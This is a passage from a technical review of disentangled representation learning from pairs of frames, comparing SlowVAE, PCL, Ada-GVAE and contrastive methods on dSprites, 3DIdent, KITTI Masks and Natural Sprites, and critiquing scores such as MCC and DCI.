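The test favours SlowFlow in two ways, though. SlowFlow assumes Laplace noise, which is correct here, whereas PCL has to learn the form of the dependence. The score also uses linear correlation, which penalises PCL when a recovered factor is a curved function of the true one, even though PCL's theory allows this. A rank correlation would have shown how much of the gap between the methods comes from curvature and how much from mixing of the factors.

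### A contrastive loss with absolute distance

The contrastive method of Zimmermann and colleagues needs neither a decoder nor an invertible network. An encoder f maps each image to a list of coordinates, and training compares an image x with its partner x̃ and with M unrelated images x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻. The loss is the average of

−log [ e^(−δ(f(x), f(x̃))/τ) / (e^(−δ(f(x), f(x̃))/τ) + Σᵢ e^(−δ(f(x), f(xᵢ⁻))/τ)) ],

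where τ is a positive constant. For Laplace changes, δ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, known as the L1 distance. The loss is low if partners are close together and unrelated images are far apart. An encoder that gave every image the same coordinates would do badly, because it couldn't distinguish the partner from the other images.

The method fails if the two images in a pair are no more alike than unrelated images. Zimmermann and colleagues made the distribution of the factors more and more concentrated while keeping the changes within pairs the same size. The encoder still recovered the factors when the distribution was considerably more concentrated, but recovery dropped sharply once the factors varied less across the data set than within a pair.

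An encoder also fails when its output is forced into the wrong shape. Contrastive learning usually scales every encoding to length 1, which puts it on a sphere. In 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot, ten factors control position, rotation, colour and lighting, and together they fill a ten-dimensional box. An encoder whose output was also a box reached an MCC of 98.3% on this data, compared with 42.4% for one whose output was a sphere.

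### Separating sparsity from the shape of the factor space

Simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) help separate the effect of sparse changes from that of a box-shaped factor space. They drew ten factors uniformly from a box and mixed them with a random invertible network. They varied the true distribution of the changes, the distribution assumed by the loss, and whether they confined the encoder's output to a box. Each MCC is an average over five runs. An α of 3 denotes a generalized Laplace distribution of changes, with lighter tails than a Gaussian.

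| True changes | Changes assumed by the loss | Encoder's output | MCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | box | 98.6 |
| α = 3 | α = 3 | box | 99.9 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | box | 99.8 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | box | 99.8 |
| α = 3 | Laplace | box | 98.8 |
| Laplace | Laplace | unbounded | 98.6 |
| α = 3 | α = 3 | unbounded | 99.9 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | unbounded | 58.3 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | unbounded | 59.7 |
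| Gaussian | α = 3 | unbounded | 43.8 |

With supervised training on the true factors, the same encoder reached 99.9% or more, and the raw observations scored 46.6%.

Every run with a box did well, whether or not the loss matched the changes. This supports the explanation that the encoder finds the axes from the sides of the box. Only the unbounded runs show what the changes contribute.

In unbounded space, Laplace changes were enough to identify the factors when the loss assumed them, and so were changes with α = 3. This agrees with the theory that, for an accurate model, changes must be non-Gaussian but need not be sparse. Sparse changes in the data did not help when the loss assumed Gaussian ones, and the MCC of 59.7% was almost the same as when the changes were Gaussian.

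An encoder can score this low and still retain the factors. For the Gaussian loss in unbounded space, a linear function of the learned coordinates explained 99.6% of the variance of the true factors. The encoder had undone the nonlinear mixing but left a linear one. An MCC just below 60% is about what one would expect from a random rotation of ten factors.

A Laplace model should recover the wrong axes if the true changes have lighter tails than a Gaussian, as an earlier calculation showed for uniform changes. Zimmermann and colleagues paired a Laplace loss with α = 3 only in the box, where the sides can correct this mistake. They did not try the same pairing in unbounded space, which would have been an important test of whether a sparse prior can do harm.

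On 3DIdent, the MCC stayed at 98.4% when the pairs were changed from Gaussian to Laplace, but both cases used a Gaussian loss and restricted the output to a box. With Gaussian pairs and an unbounded output, the MCC fell to 54.9%, although a linear function still explained 96.4% of the variance. These results show that contrastive learning can recover factors from fairly complex images, but they do not test a sparse prior.

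Artificially altered copies of an image, the usual source of partners in contrastive learning, worked much worse. With random crops and colour changes, the MCC on 3DIdent was 46.3%, and a linear function explained only 45.5% of the variance. In 2024, Rusak and colleagues argued that such alterations change all the factors, but by very different amounts. They modified the loss to account for this. On the photo datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the modified loss recovered more of the information that ordinary training discards, but made the representations less accurate for classification.

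### Frame pairs made from dSprites

For images, the main test of SlowVAE used dSprites, a standard set of 737,280 pictures of a white shape on a black background. It contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions in each direction. The pictures are not in any order, so Klindt and colleagues had to construct the pairs.

The first picture in each of their *Laplace pairs* is random. For the second, they chose each factor's value at random, with probabilities from a Laplace distribution (λ = 1) that favours values near the first picture's. They rejected values outside the factor's range and pairs in which nothing changed.

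Klindt and colleagues counted the changes in 10,000 such pairs from each data set and report that with λ = 1, "most of the factors change most of the time". As a rough estimate, if the probabilities depend on how many steps apart two values are on the factor's grid, about 2.5 of the five factors change in an average pair, and exactly one changes in only 18% of pairs.

The pairs do not quite fit the sparse model either, because a factor on a grid often stays exactly the same, which the model rules out. Under the same assumption about steps, at least one factor stays fixed in about 97% of pairs. Ada-GVAE, the method of Locatello and colleagues that estimates which coordinates two images share, assumes that at least one factor stays fixed.

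The researchers also made *uniform pairs*, modelled on those of Locatello and colleagues. In each pair, one to four factors change, with each number equally likely, and a changed factor can take any other value. An average of 2.5 factors change, as in the Laplace pairs, so the main difference is probably how far the factors move.

The table gives average scores over ten random seeds. DCI disentanglement, a second measure, trains a classifier to predict each factor from the learned coordinates and checks whether each coordinate is important for only one factor. A perfect score is 100.

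| Method | MCC, Laplace pairs | MCC, uniform pairs | DCI, Laplace pairs | DCI, uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 69.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 47.7 |
| PCL | 67.9 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 42.4 |
| Ada-GVAE | 56.9 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 32.3 |

SlowVAE has the highest average in every column. On the Laplace pairs, it leads PCL in MCC by only 1.9 points, less than the variation between seeds, but its lead in DCI is much clearer.

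Klindt and colleagues were surprised that SlowVAE also did best on the uniform pairs, which break its assumptions. Part of the reason may be that Ada-GVAE did worse in their experiments than in the original study by Locatello and colleagues. That study reported a median DCI of 47.9 for Ada-GVAE on dSprites, close to SlowVAE's median of 50.0 on the uniform pairs. The original study's pairs were easier for Ada-GVAE because only one factor changed in at least half of them. Locatello and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each seed.

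### A Gaussian-type prior

To test whether the Laplace prior was responsible for these results, Klindt and colleagues replaced it with the encoder's own normal distribution for the first frame, which served as the prior for the second. If the distributions for the two frames have the same standard deviation σ, the penalty for a change of m is quadratic, m²/(2σ²), as in slow feature analysis.

Klindt and colleagues trained this model on the Laplace pairs from dSprites with six values of γ between 1 and 16. Its MCC was between 45.0% and 52.0%, compared with 69.8% for SlowVAE, and its DCI score was at most 22.9, compared with 65.4 for SlowVAE. A poor choice of γ therefore cannot explain the difference, which they take as confirmation that a Gaussian prior leads to entangled representations.

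The comparison changes more than α. SlowVAE's prior has a fixed width, set by λ, whereas the encoder in the altered model controls the width and can reduce the penalty by making its distributions broader. A Gaussian prior with a fixed width would have isolated the effect of the shape. The simulations of Zimmermann and colleagues in unbounded space come closer to such a test, since they changed only the distance in the loss. The MCC on Laplace data fell from 98.6% to 59.7%.

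The true changes on dSprites may contain clues to the factors besides sparsity. If λ = 1 refers to grid steps, the factors change at very different rates relative to their ranges. In units of each factor's standard deviation, λ would be about 9 for position but only 1.7 for size. SlowVAE sets λ to 6 for both. Unequal rates can break the rotational symmetry even when the changes are Gaussian, but only a model that allows for different rates can use them.

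### Other image sets

Klindt and colleagues also tested SlowVAE on four other standard datasets: SmallNORB (photographs of toys), Cars3D (models of cars), Shapes3D (simple objects in a room) and MPI3D (a robot arm). They did not report an MCC for these datasets. They took Ada-GVAE's scores from the study by Locatello and colleagues instead of retraining it.

The table gives medians. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) measures how much more information the best coordinate contains about a factor than the second best. It is high if a single coordinate holds nearly all the information about each factor.

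| Image set | DCI, Ada-GVAE | DCI, SlowVAE | MIG, Ada-GVAE | MIG, SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 47.9 | 65.5 | 26.6 | 28.2 |
| SmallNORB | 33.8 | 42.7 | 25.6 | 25.8 |
| Cars3D | 54.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Shapes3D | 94.6 | 85.6 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| MPI3D | 40.1 | 35.9 | 28.4 | 32.0 |

On Shapes3D and MPI3D, Ada-GVAE scores higher on DCI and SlowVAE scores higher on MIG. On MPI3D, Ada-GVAE also scores higher on most of the other measures, including one where it scores 62.1 and SlowVAE scores 42.4. The better method therefore depends on the images and the measure.

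The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because SlowVAE learned from Laplace pairs and Ada-GVAE from pairs that often differed in only one factor. When SlowVAE learned from uniform pairs, which are closer to Ada-GVAE's, its DCI score was below Ada-GVAE's on every data set except dSprites. Model selection favoured Ada-GVAE, because Locatello and colleagues chose its settings for each data set and seed, whereas SlowVAE had the same settings throughout.

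### Angles and categories

The MCC near 70% on dSprites is not comparable to the 98% in simulations, because even a perfect encoding of some dSprites factors can get a low MCC. These factors are orientation, which is an angle, and shape, which is a category, whereas all the factors in the simulations are ordinary continuous quantities.

A coordinate that follows the sine of the sprite's angle rises and falls once as the sprite makes a full turn, but the angle's label only rises, from 0 to 360 degrees. Klindt and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 75% in this case. For the cosine it is zero, because the curve is symmetric about 180 degrees. The score therefore depends on which direction counts as zero degrees, and that choice is arbitrary.

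Symmetric shapes make the problem worse because several orientation labels belong to the same picture: an ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn. Klindt and colleagues found that in several models, the coordinate for orientation completed one cycle per turn for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square. For waves of this kind, the rank correlation is at most 75%, 38% and 19% respectively, or 44% for all three shapes together. No function of the image could exceed 66% if the orientations are spread evenly over the circle.

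Shape has a different problem, because its labels (1 for square, 2 for ellipse and 3 for heart) are in an arbitrary order. A coordinate may separate the shapes perfectly but put them in another order, and four of the six possible orders give a correlation of only 50%. In one comparison by Klindt and colleagues, PCL had a much higher correlation for shape than SlowVAE, although a plot showed that SlowVAE separated the three shapes more clearly. They suggest trying every order of the labels and keeping the best, but this is impractical for datasets such as Cars3D, which has 183 car types.

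Because of these effects, a model that encodes all five factors separately can have an MCC anywhere between 70% and 89%, assuming that size and the two positions score 100%, shape scores 50% or 100%, and a wave-like orientation scores between 0% and 44%. SlowVAE's 69.8% is just below this range, though its DCI score of 65.4 suggests that it did not separate all five factors. A gap of a few MCC points between two methods on dSprites may therefore reflect the order of the shapes or the phase of a wave instead of better disentanglement.

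3DIdent avoids both problems because its angles cover only half a turn, its teapot has no rotational symmetry, and none of its factors is a category. *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) instead introduces a score for factors such as rotations. The score measures how well a representation captures the symmetry itself, so an angle does not need to fit on a straight line.

### Other defects of the scores

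Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, systematically tested the common measures. They constructed encodings of known quality instead of training models, so any wrong score had to come from a flaw in the measure. No measure was reliable in every situation.

Their results confirm the problem with waves. The MCC was about 85% when they encoded each factor as a sine and a cosine, and about 65% when they spread each factor over ten coordinates, even though the factors were fully recoverable in both cases. DCI stayed close to 100% because its predictor can combine several coordinates.

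Other defects make scores too high:

- **Correlated factors.** The MCC of most linear mixtures rises as the factors become more correlated. For example, the encoding (z₁ + 0.5z₂, z₂ + 0.5z₁) has an MCC of 89% if the factors are independent and 99% if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same.
- **Missing factors.** If an encoding has fewer coordinates than there are factors, the usual MCC scores only the matched pairs. It can therefore be 100% for an encoding that contains one factor out of ten.
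- **Extra coordinates.** The DCI score of an entangled encoding rose from about 42% to 80% as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors.
- **Small samples.** With half as many coordinates as test samples, pure noise had an MCC of 83%, because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations.

Correlated factors and small samples are not a concern for the dSprites results, because the test factors were independent and Klindt and colleagues used 10,000 samples, at which noise would produce a score of only a few per cent. Their models had more coordinates than factors, and the MCC was averaged over all the factors, so missing factors lowered the score, as they should. Extra coordinates may have raised the DCI scores somewhat, but the same effect applied to all the compared models. Joshi and colleagues did not examine categories.

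### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly use different data instead of repeating the 2021 experiments. Orientation in dSprites remains difficult. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) examines a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with extra weight on the KL term, by varying two factors at a time. When only size and orientation varied, the one active coordinate encoded size, and none encoded orientation. This failure was not visible in scores averaged over all the factors.

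The paper suggests, but does not test, that this happens because orientation is cyclic, with a period that depends on the shape, and ordinary coordinates on a line cannot represent a cycle faithfully. This β-VAE learned from single images, so the result is not evidence about sparse transitions, but it does show that an average can hide the complete loss of a factor.

*DSReg* (2026) restricts the orientation of dSprites shapes to avoid symmetries and trains on pairs of frames. It samples five independent standard normal factors, each with a correlation of 0.95 between frames, and maps them onto the grids of values for the dSprites factors. DSReg first learns the factors up to a linear mixture, without reconstructing images, and then searches for the right rotation. Over 20 runs, it did better than two VAE methods and LeJEPA, an earlier method that also avoids reconstruction.

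But a linear function of DSReg's learned coordinates explained only about 53% of the variance of the factors. Rotating the coordinates cannot change that figure, so most of the remaining error came from the encoder and not from the choice of axes. In the unbounded Gaussian simulations of 2021, by contrast, the encoder recovered nearly everything about the factors except their axes.

SlowVAE has done badly on data that break its assumptions. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) uses simulated event sequences in which events in one hidden process make later events in others more or less likely. The average MCC over five versions of the simulation was 11.5% for SlowVAE, 14.1% for an ordinary β-VAE, 37.5% for PCL and 83.7% for MUTATE, the paper's own method.

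SlowVAE may have scored low because its prior allows neither influences between factors nor dependence on events more than one step back. Poor optimisation may also have contributed, since training usually stopped improving within the first pass through the data, which triggered an automatic stop. The original settings may not suit this kind of data.

*CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated scenes with known factors and known causes. In its video tests, a baseline network first compresses each frame separately, and the tested methods then model how the frames depend on one another.

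*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) starts instead from the internal features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, already trained on other data. With these features, iVAE reached MCCs of 68–71% on CausalVerse scenes, and its coordinates together explained at least 99.8% of the variance of the factors. The coordinates contained nearly all the information about the factors but did not match them one to one, so the main remaining problem for these scenes is again finding the axes.

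## Tests on natural video

Scoring a method on natural video requires real changes between frames and a record of the true factors, but ordinary footage has no such record. In 2020, Klindt and colleagues built two data sets that give up some realism to provide one. Natural Sprites combines artificial pictures with real motion. KITTI Masks has real outlines and motion, but no colour, texture or background.

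### Natural Sprites and KITTI Masks

Each example in Natural Sprites is a pair of pictures of a white shape that moves and changes size as a real object did between two consecutive YouTube-VOS masks. Klindt and colleagues excluded frames in which the object's area was in the smallest or largest 5%, leaving 207,794 pairs of measurements. A program then draws a square, a triangle, a four-pointed star or a shape with four spokes, in one of 40 orientations. The true factors are the program's five numerical inputs: horizontal position, vertical position, size, shape and orientation.

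Shape and orientation stay the same within a pair. Real objects roughly keep their shape, but they also turn. The researchers fixed the orientation to avoid inventing its motion. Two of the five factors therefore never change, and the pairs contain no information that could separate these two from each other. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it assumes that every factor changes at least slightly.

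The data set has a continuous version, which keeps the measured values, and a discrete version, which rounds them to six sizes and 32 positions in each direction, as in dSprites. The discrete version allows the use of scores such as DCI, whose standard implementation needs discrete labels.

KITTI Masks contains black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels, each showing the outline of one pedestrian. It has 2,120 sequences and 84,626 frames, after the removal of masks with fewer than 30 pixels. During training, the researchers shifted both frames of a pair by the same random amount, up to five pixels in each direction, and rotated them by up to two degrees. This adds variety but leaves the changes between frames essentially as they were.

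The factors that generated a real outline are unknown, so the score uses the mask's measured horizontal position, vertical position and area instead. All three are easy to calculate from the pixels, but the test is whether a network separates them without labels. Outlines also change as people stride and turn. The score doesn't measure these changes, but a network has to encode them to reconstruct the outline.

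### Scores on the two data sets

The table gives the average and standard deviation of the MCC, in per cent, over ten random seeds. The frames in a KITTI pair are either adjacent, with an average gap of 0.05 seconds, or up to five frames apart, with an average gap of 0.15 seconds.

| Method | KITTI Masks, 0.05 s | KITTI Masks, 0.15 s | Natural Sprites, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 66.1 ± 4.5 | 79.6 ± 5.8 | 49.1 ± 4.0 |
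| Ada-GVAE | 62.6 ± 7.5 | 67.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 4.8 |
| PCL | 52.6 ± 5.1 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 51.7 ± 3.0 |

SlowVAE clearly outperforms the other two methods on KITTI Masks at the longer gap. At the shorter gap, its lead over Ada-GVAE is small compared with the variation between seeds. On Natural Sprites, all three methods perform about equally badly.

Klindt and colleagues suggest that the scores on Natural Sprites are so close because two of the factors are a category and an angle, which the MCC measures poorly, but this can explain only part of the result. Three of the four shapes look the same after a quarter turn, so a smooth encoder could reach a correlation of at most about 27% with the orientation labels. But an encoder with separate coordinates for position and size would score 100% on three of the five factors, and so at least 60% overall. All three methods average less than that, so they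 failed to recover even the factors that change, at least in a typical run.

Results on the discrete version confirm this. SlowVAE's DCI score is 18.9 on that version, compared with 65.4 on the Laplace pairs from dSprites. The two datasets have similar pictures and the same number of sizes, orientations and positions, but differ mainly in how the factors vary.

Because KITTI Masks has only three factors, a model can get a fairly high MCC on it without finding the right axes. If a model recovered three independent normal factors perfectly except for a random rotation, its MCC would average a little over 80% and could not fall below about 62%, by a calculation that is not in the paper. SlowVAE's 79.6% is therefore not enough to show that it found the right axes. PCL's scores are too low for a rotation to be the only problem, so PCL must have lost information about the three factors or mixed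 them with something else, such as the pedestrian's pose.

The individual correlations, which Klindt and colleagues show for the best model of each kind at the longer gap, are more informative. In the SlowVAE model, the three matched coordinates correlate 95% with vertical position, 81% with horizontal position and 95% with area, and none correlates more than 10% with another factor. A rotation that lowered one correlation to 81% would have raised others well above 10%, so this model did separate the factors, though it encoded horizontal position imperfectly. The best Ada-GVAE model has unwanted correlations of up to 27%, and the best PCL model up to 48%.

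In his thesis, Sharma reports 90.6% performance on position and scale. This appears to be the score of the single best SlowVAE model, since the average over seeds is 79.6%.

### Why a longer gap helps SlowVAE

SlowVAE's score rose by 13.5 points when the gap between frames grew from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. In further tests with longer gaps, the score rose at first and then levelled off. Klindt and colleagues suggest that longer gaps may help because frames further apart differ more, so each pair contains more information, and because a longer gap raises the α of the changes towards 1, the value SlowVAE assumes.

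The noise in SlowVAE's encoder suggests a third explanation. Changes much smaller than the encoder's standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for a coordinate at rest, give almost no information about the axes. At the shorter gap, the standard deviation of horizontal movement is only about one pixel. If the pedestrians' positions have a spread of, say, 15 pixels, a typical movement is 0.07 in the encoder's units, so most pairs give little information. Zimmermann and colleagues instead blame SlowVAE's decoder, which they consider too limited.

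Their own contrastive method is much less sensitive to the time gap. With a Laplace loss and unbounded output, it scores 77.1% at 0.05 seconds and 79.4% at 0.15 seconds. This fits both explanations, because the method has neither a decoder nor noise in its encoder.

### Laplace and Gaussian losses on the same masks

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their method on KITTI Masks in 2021, using the same encoder architecture as Klindt and colleagues. As in their simulations, they varied what the loss assumes about the changes and the shape of the encoder's output. The table gives the MCC in per cent, again over ten seeds.

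| Changes assumed by the loss | Encoder's output | 0.05 s | 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | unbounded | 77.1 ± 1.0 | 79.4 ± 1.9 |
| Laplace | box | 74.1 ± 4.4 | 80.9 ± 3.8 |
| Gaussian | unbounded | 58.3 ± 5.4 | 60.2 ± 8.7 |
| Gaussian | box | 59.9 ± 5.5 | 68.4 ± 6.7 |

The Laplace loss scores 12 to 19 points higher than the Gaussian loss in every comparison. The two losses differ only in how they measure distance, so this is the cleanest evidence that assuming sparsity helps with natural changes. With a box, the Gaussian loss scored almost 100% in simulations, but it still trails the Laplace loss on natural video. The simulated factors filled a box evenly, but pedestrians' positions and sizes probably do not, so the sides of the box provide less information about the axes.

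The reason the Laplace loss does better is less clear. In the simulations, a linear regression on the true factors showed that the Gaussian loss had recovered everything except the axes. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report this regression for KITTI Masks, but three of the four Gaussian scores are below about 62%, the minimum for a pure rotation, so the Gaussian loss must have done something worse than rotate the factors. It may give too much weight to rare, extreme changes, since a change ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The Laplace loss would then do better partly because it tolerates outliers, which is still a benefit of matching the heavy tails, but not the one the identifiability proofs describe.

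### A Gaussian-type prior that does almost as well

The corresponding test for SlowVAE gave more mixed results. Klindt and colleagues repeated their dSprites experiment with a Gaussian-type prior, again trying six values of γ, the weight on the penalty for change.

| Prior | γ | KITTI Masks, 0.05 s | KITTI Masks, 0.15 s | Natural Sprites, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-type | 1 | 38.4 | 60.9 | 34.2 |
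| Gaussian-type | 2 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 32.4 |
| Gaussian-type | 4 | 51.8 | 67.9 | 33.7 |
| Gaussian-type | 8 | 59.0 | 73.8 | 32.7 |
| Gaussian-type | 10 | 57.4 | 78.2 | 33.2 |
| Gaussian-type | 16 | 63.1 | 69.6 | 35.2 |
| Laplace (SlowVAE) | 10 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 49.1 |

On Natural Sprites, the Gaussian-type prior scores more than 13 points below SlowVAE at every value of γ tried. On KITTI Masks at 0.15 seconds, its best score is 78.2%, against 79.6% for SlowVAE, a difference well within the noise because both scores vary by about six points between seeds. At 0.05 seconds, its best score is three points below SlowVAE's, also within the noise. That score came from the largest γ tried, so a larger one might have done better.

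Klindt and colleagues summarise the experiment as a drastic reduction in scores, "particularly on dSprites and Natural Sprites". That is fair for those two data sets but leaves out the near tie on the only one with real outlines. SlowVAE is easier to tune, since its settings were the same for every data set, whereas picking the best of six values of γ requires knowing the true factors. But if a well-tuned Gaussian-type prior can reach the same score, SlowVAE's result at 0.15 seconds is not good evidence that sparsity is what identifies the factors.

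The decoder may explain why the prior matters so little here. Sharma points to research showing that the VAE objective favours decoders in which different coordinates have perpendicular effects on the pixels. If the effects also differ in strength, this preference can single out particular axes without using the changes over time. Pedestrians are tall and narrow, so moving an outline sideways changes more pixels than moving it up. If the outline is 30 pixels high and 10 wide, a one-pixel move alters 60 pixels sideways but only 20 upwards. For a square, the two numbers would be equal, so diagonal axes would work just as well. This explanation would fit the results on both data sets, as well as the failure of the Gaussian contrastive loss on KITTI Masks, since that method has no decoder. Nobody seems to have tested it, though a simple test would be to repeat the experiment with outlines that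 are as wide as they are tall.

Learning from changes over time clearly helps, so the decoder's preference cannot be the whole explanation. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* also used KITTI Masks in 2021, and its method, LEAP, did considerably better than two VAE variants that learn from single images. A Gaussian-type prior uses time too, by favoring coordinates that change slowly. That may be enough to separate a pedestrian's position and size from quicker changes, such as leg movement.

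### Shuffling the factors

Theorem 1 assumes that the factors change independently, but in real masks, large changes in position and area tend to coincide. To test whether this matters, Klindt and colleagues made a shuffled version of Natural Sprites, in which the horizontal movement might come from one clip, the vertical movement from another and the change in size from a third. Shuffling removes the dependence between the factors but preserves each one's heavy-tailed distribution.

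| Natural Sprites | Score | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | MCC | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Discrete | MCC | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| Discrete | DCI | 18.9 | 17.6 |

SlowVAE's gain of 3.8 points on the continuous version narrowly missed statistical significance. With ten seeds per condition and standard deviations of about four, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to almost eight points. On the discrete version, shuffling lowered the scores, significantly so on three of the seven measures. Klindt and colleagues conclude that these preliminary results do not support the idea that SlowVAE relies on independent factors, and they call for more research.

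The test can rule out little more than a large effect of dependence on this data set. An MCC near 50% means that SlowVAE failed to recover position and size with or without the dependence, so something else was limiting it. Without that limit, dependence might matter more. The shuffling also removed two kinds of dependence at once, because each factor's starting value moved to the new clip along with its change. An object's size may be related to its position in the picture as well as to how far it moves.

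This test would be more informative on KITTI Masks, where SlowVAE does better. But it would require combining the movement of one pedestrian with the growth of another, which can't be done to a real outline without redrawing it.

LEAP offers indirect evidence about those masks. It allows every factor to depend on the earlier values of all the others, yet it scored only slightly differently from SlowVAE. In the learned model, each factor depended almost entirely on its own earlier values, so the paper describes the factors as rather independent. This is compatible with the dependence that Klindt and colleagues found, because LEAP's linear model shows only whether a pedestrian's position helps to predict their next size, not whether position and size tend to change a lot at the same moment.

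### A physical experiment with known factors

Another way to get real images with known factors is to control the scene. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a light tunnel, a closed box with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. The light passes through two polarizers, filters that together dim it by an amount that depends on the angle between them. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known for every picture.

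The researchers tested three methods of causal representation learning, which tries to recover factors that may influence one another. They chose the inputs so that the factors met each method's assumptions, and physics determined only how the factors produced the measurements. They repeated every test with a simulator that produces similar pictures without noise.

| Method | What it learns from | Simulated data | Real data |
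|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | interventions on one factor at a time | MCC of 89% | MCC of 29% |
| Multiview | camera and sensors that share some factors | colours recovered, angles not | colours recovered, angles not |
| CITRIS | sequences with labelled interventions | R² of 0.12 | R² of 0.09 |

R² is the share of a factor's variance that its own coordinates explain, so CITRIS should have come close to 1.

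The generator did satisfy one important assumption, that different inputs give different pictures, because reflections at the edge of the image reveal the position of each polarizer. A network trained with labels could reliably predict all five factors from the pictures.

The data violated the assumption that the same inputs always give the same picture. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add noise that becomes stronger or weaker as the polarizers turn. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to such noise, since it did well on simulated data without it. They could not explain the other two methods' failures this way, because those methods did no better on the simulated data. Imperfect training may be part of the reason. For CITRIS, they also left out a step of the original procedure that selects models using the true factors, because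 a real user would not have them.

The multiview method recovered the lamp's colours but not the polarizer angles, the reverse of what theory would suggest. One set of sensors gave similar readings for different colours, which breaks an assumption of the theory, whereas a separate sensor measured each polarizer angle almost perfectly. The network for the camera images had not captured the angles.

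None of the three methods relies on heavy-tailed changes, so the experiment does not test SlowVAE. But the tunnel accepts any sequence of inputs, so researchers could program sparse transitions and test SlowVAE on the resulting pictures. Theorem 1 also assumes a generator without noise. A failure would be more informative than a success. Gamella and colleagues argue that a method that fails in such a simple, controlled system will probably fail in more complex ones, while a method that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

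### Robots, motion capture and full-colour video

None of these tests has identified the factors behind unconstrained, full-colour video. Sharma wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated real-world disentanglement, and that the work on sparse transitions had used masks and measurements taken from videos but never the videos themselves. Klindt and colleagues had named YouTube-VOS as the logical next step. It would be much harder than KITTI Masks because it contains many types of objects and environments, often with several objects in one frame.

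Some real recordings come closer but lack either natural motion or known factors. MPI3D contains photographs of a robot arm, but Klindt and colleagues paired them according to an artificial Laplace distribution rather than the arm's own movements. The LEAP paper used motion-capture recordings of a person walking, with 62 measurements at each moment. Three of the learned coordinates explained most of the variation and seemed to correspond to rotations of the body about three axes. The true factors were unknown, so the researchers could only judge this by eye.

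Judging by eye can miss real differences. For KITTI Masks, Klindt and colleagues varied one coordinate at a time, drew the resulting outlines, and saw no significant difference between SlowVAE and an ordinary β-VAE. They found the difference only when they compared the coordinates with measured positions and sizes.

Other substitutes for known factors have similar weaknesses. Sharma describes methods that can divide natural video from YouTube into objects, and researchers can check the results against hand-drawn masks. But a network can outline every object correctly without having a separate part of its representation for each one, let alone a separate coordinate for each object's position or size.

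A direct test would need labels for many more factors. Sharma recommends ImageNet-X as one source. It contains photographs in which people have labelled how the objects vary, but the labels are not continuous and the photographs are not video. Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but Sharma points out that if researchers can only test for factors that existing models already recognise, the practical use of a method that recovers those factors without labels is unclear.
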